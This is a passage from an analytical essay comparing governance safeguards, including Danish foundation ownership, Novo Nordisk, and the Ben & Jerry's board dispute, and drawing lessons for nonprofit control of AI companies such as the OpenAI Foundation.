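Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each foundation was from its company's managers. Companies did better where the separation was greater. One explanation is that a more distant foundation board judges managers more objectively. The causation could also run the other way, if foundations get more involved when a company is in trouble, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025. That foundation put one man in charge of both boards, which moved it towards the structure that did worse in the study. The OpenAI Foundation has much the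 same problem, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

This research shows that a nonprofit can control a large commercial company for generations without ruining it, which answers a common objection to nonprofit control of AI developers. It is much weaker evidence about a company that is ten years old, needs tens of billions of dollars from outside investors and still depends on its founders, because Danish foundations mostly own mature businesses. The studies also measured outcomes such as profit and survival, and an AI company could do well on both while taking serious risks with public safety.

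### Enforcement, cost and supervision

| | Ben & Jerry's independent board | Novo Nordisk Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce the safeguard? | Individual directors, over appointments and removals. For most other promises, only the company, which the owner controls | The foundation, by voting its shares |
| Who pays for enforcing it? | The directors must find the money for a lawsuit | The foundation, from its own income |
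| Who watches the guardian? | The independent directors chose their own successors | A Danish government authority supervises the foundation |

Votes are much quicker than lawsuits. The Danish foundation replaced a board in 24 days. Ben & Jerry's directors sued in November 2024, and 21 months later they had a ruling that mostly concerned whether they were allowed to sue. By then Stever had been gone for more than a year. Even if the directors eventually win, a court is unlikely to give him his job back.

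Lawsuits also cost money, and directors who win a case about a social mission gain nothing for themselves. The merger agreement solved only a small part of this problem. It required Unilever to repay the legal fees of two named men, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, if they sued over certain promises about employees and a fund for small businesses, but it did not cover directors who sued to defend the mission. A fixed sum held by an outside trustee would have been better, because the owner could not have cut it off during a dispute.

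The charity was in an even weaker position. It had received more than $68 million over 24 years, but after the first ten years its funding depended on its work being "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". The agreement also barred its trustees from disparaging Ben & Jerry's or its management. After the directors expanded their lawsuit, Unilever demanded its first audit of the charity since the funding began and withheld most of a year's money. The charity says that the audit found no wrongdoing and that it has never received the report. Magnum stopped the funding altogether, and the charity now has to pay for its case without that money.

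The Novo Nordisk Foundation has its own fortune, so it can act without asking the company for money. If a mistake cut the company's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose about $2.8 billion. This gives it a reason to choose directors carefully, but it might also make it reluctant to put its wider purposes ahead of profit.

Both designs are weakest at supervising the people who protect the mission. Ben & Jerry's independent directors answered only to one another. If they had become careless or treated staff badly, the owner could only have asked them to remove a colleague. Magnum's term limits addressed this weakness, but the company imposed them unilaterally during a lawsuit. A neutral body that could remove directors for misconduct would have addressed it without giving the owner that power.

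Denmark has something close to this. The Danish Business Authority supervises foundations that own companies and can remove a foundation's board members in serious cases, such as when they break the law or prove unfit. It doesn't judge whether the board chose the right chief executive. Sørensen's appointment as chair of both boards was legal, so his fellow members of the foundation's board were best placed to question it.
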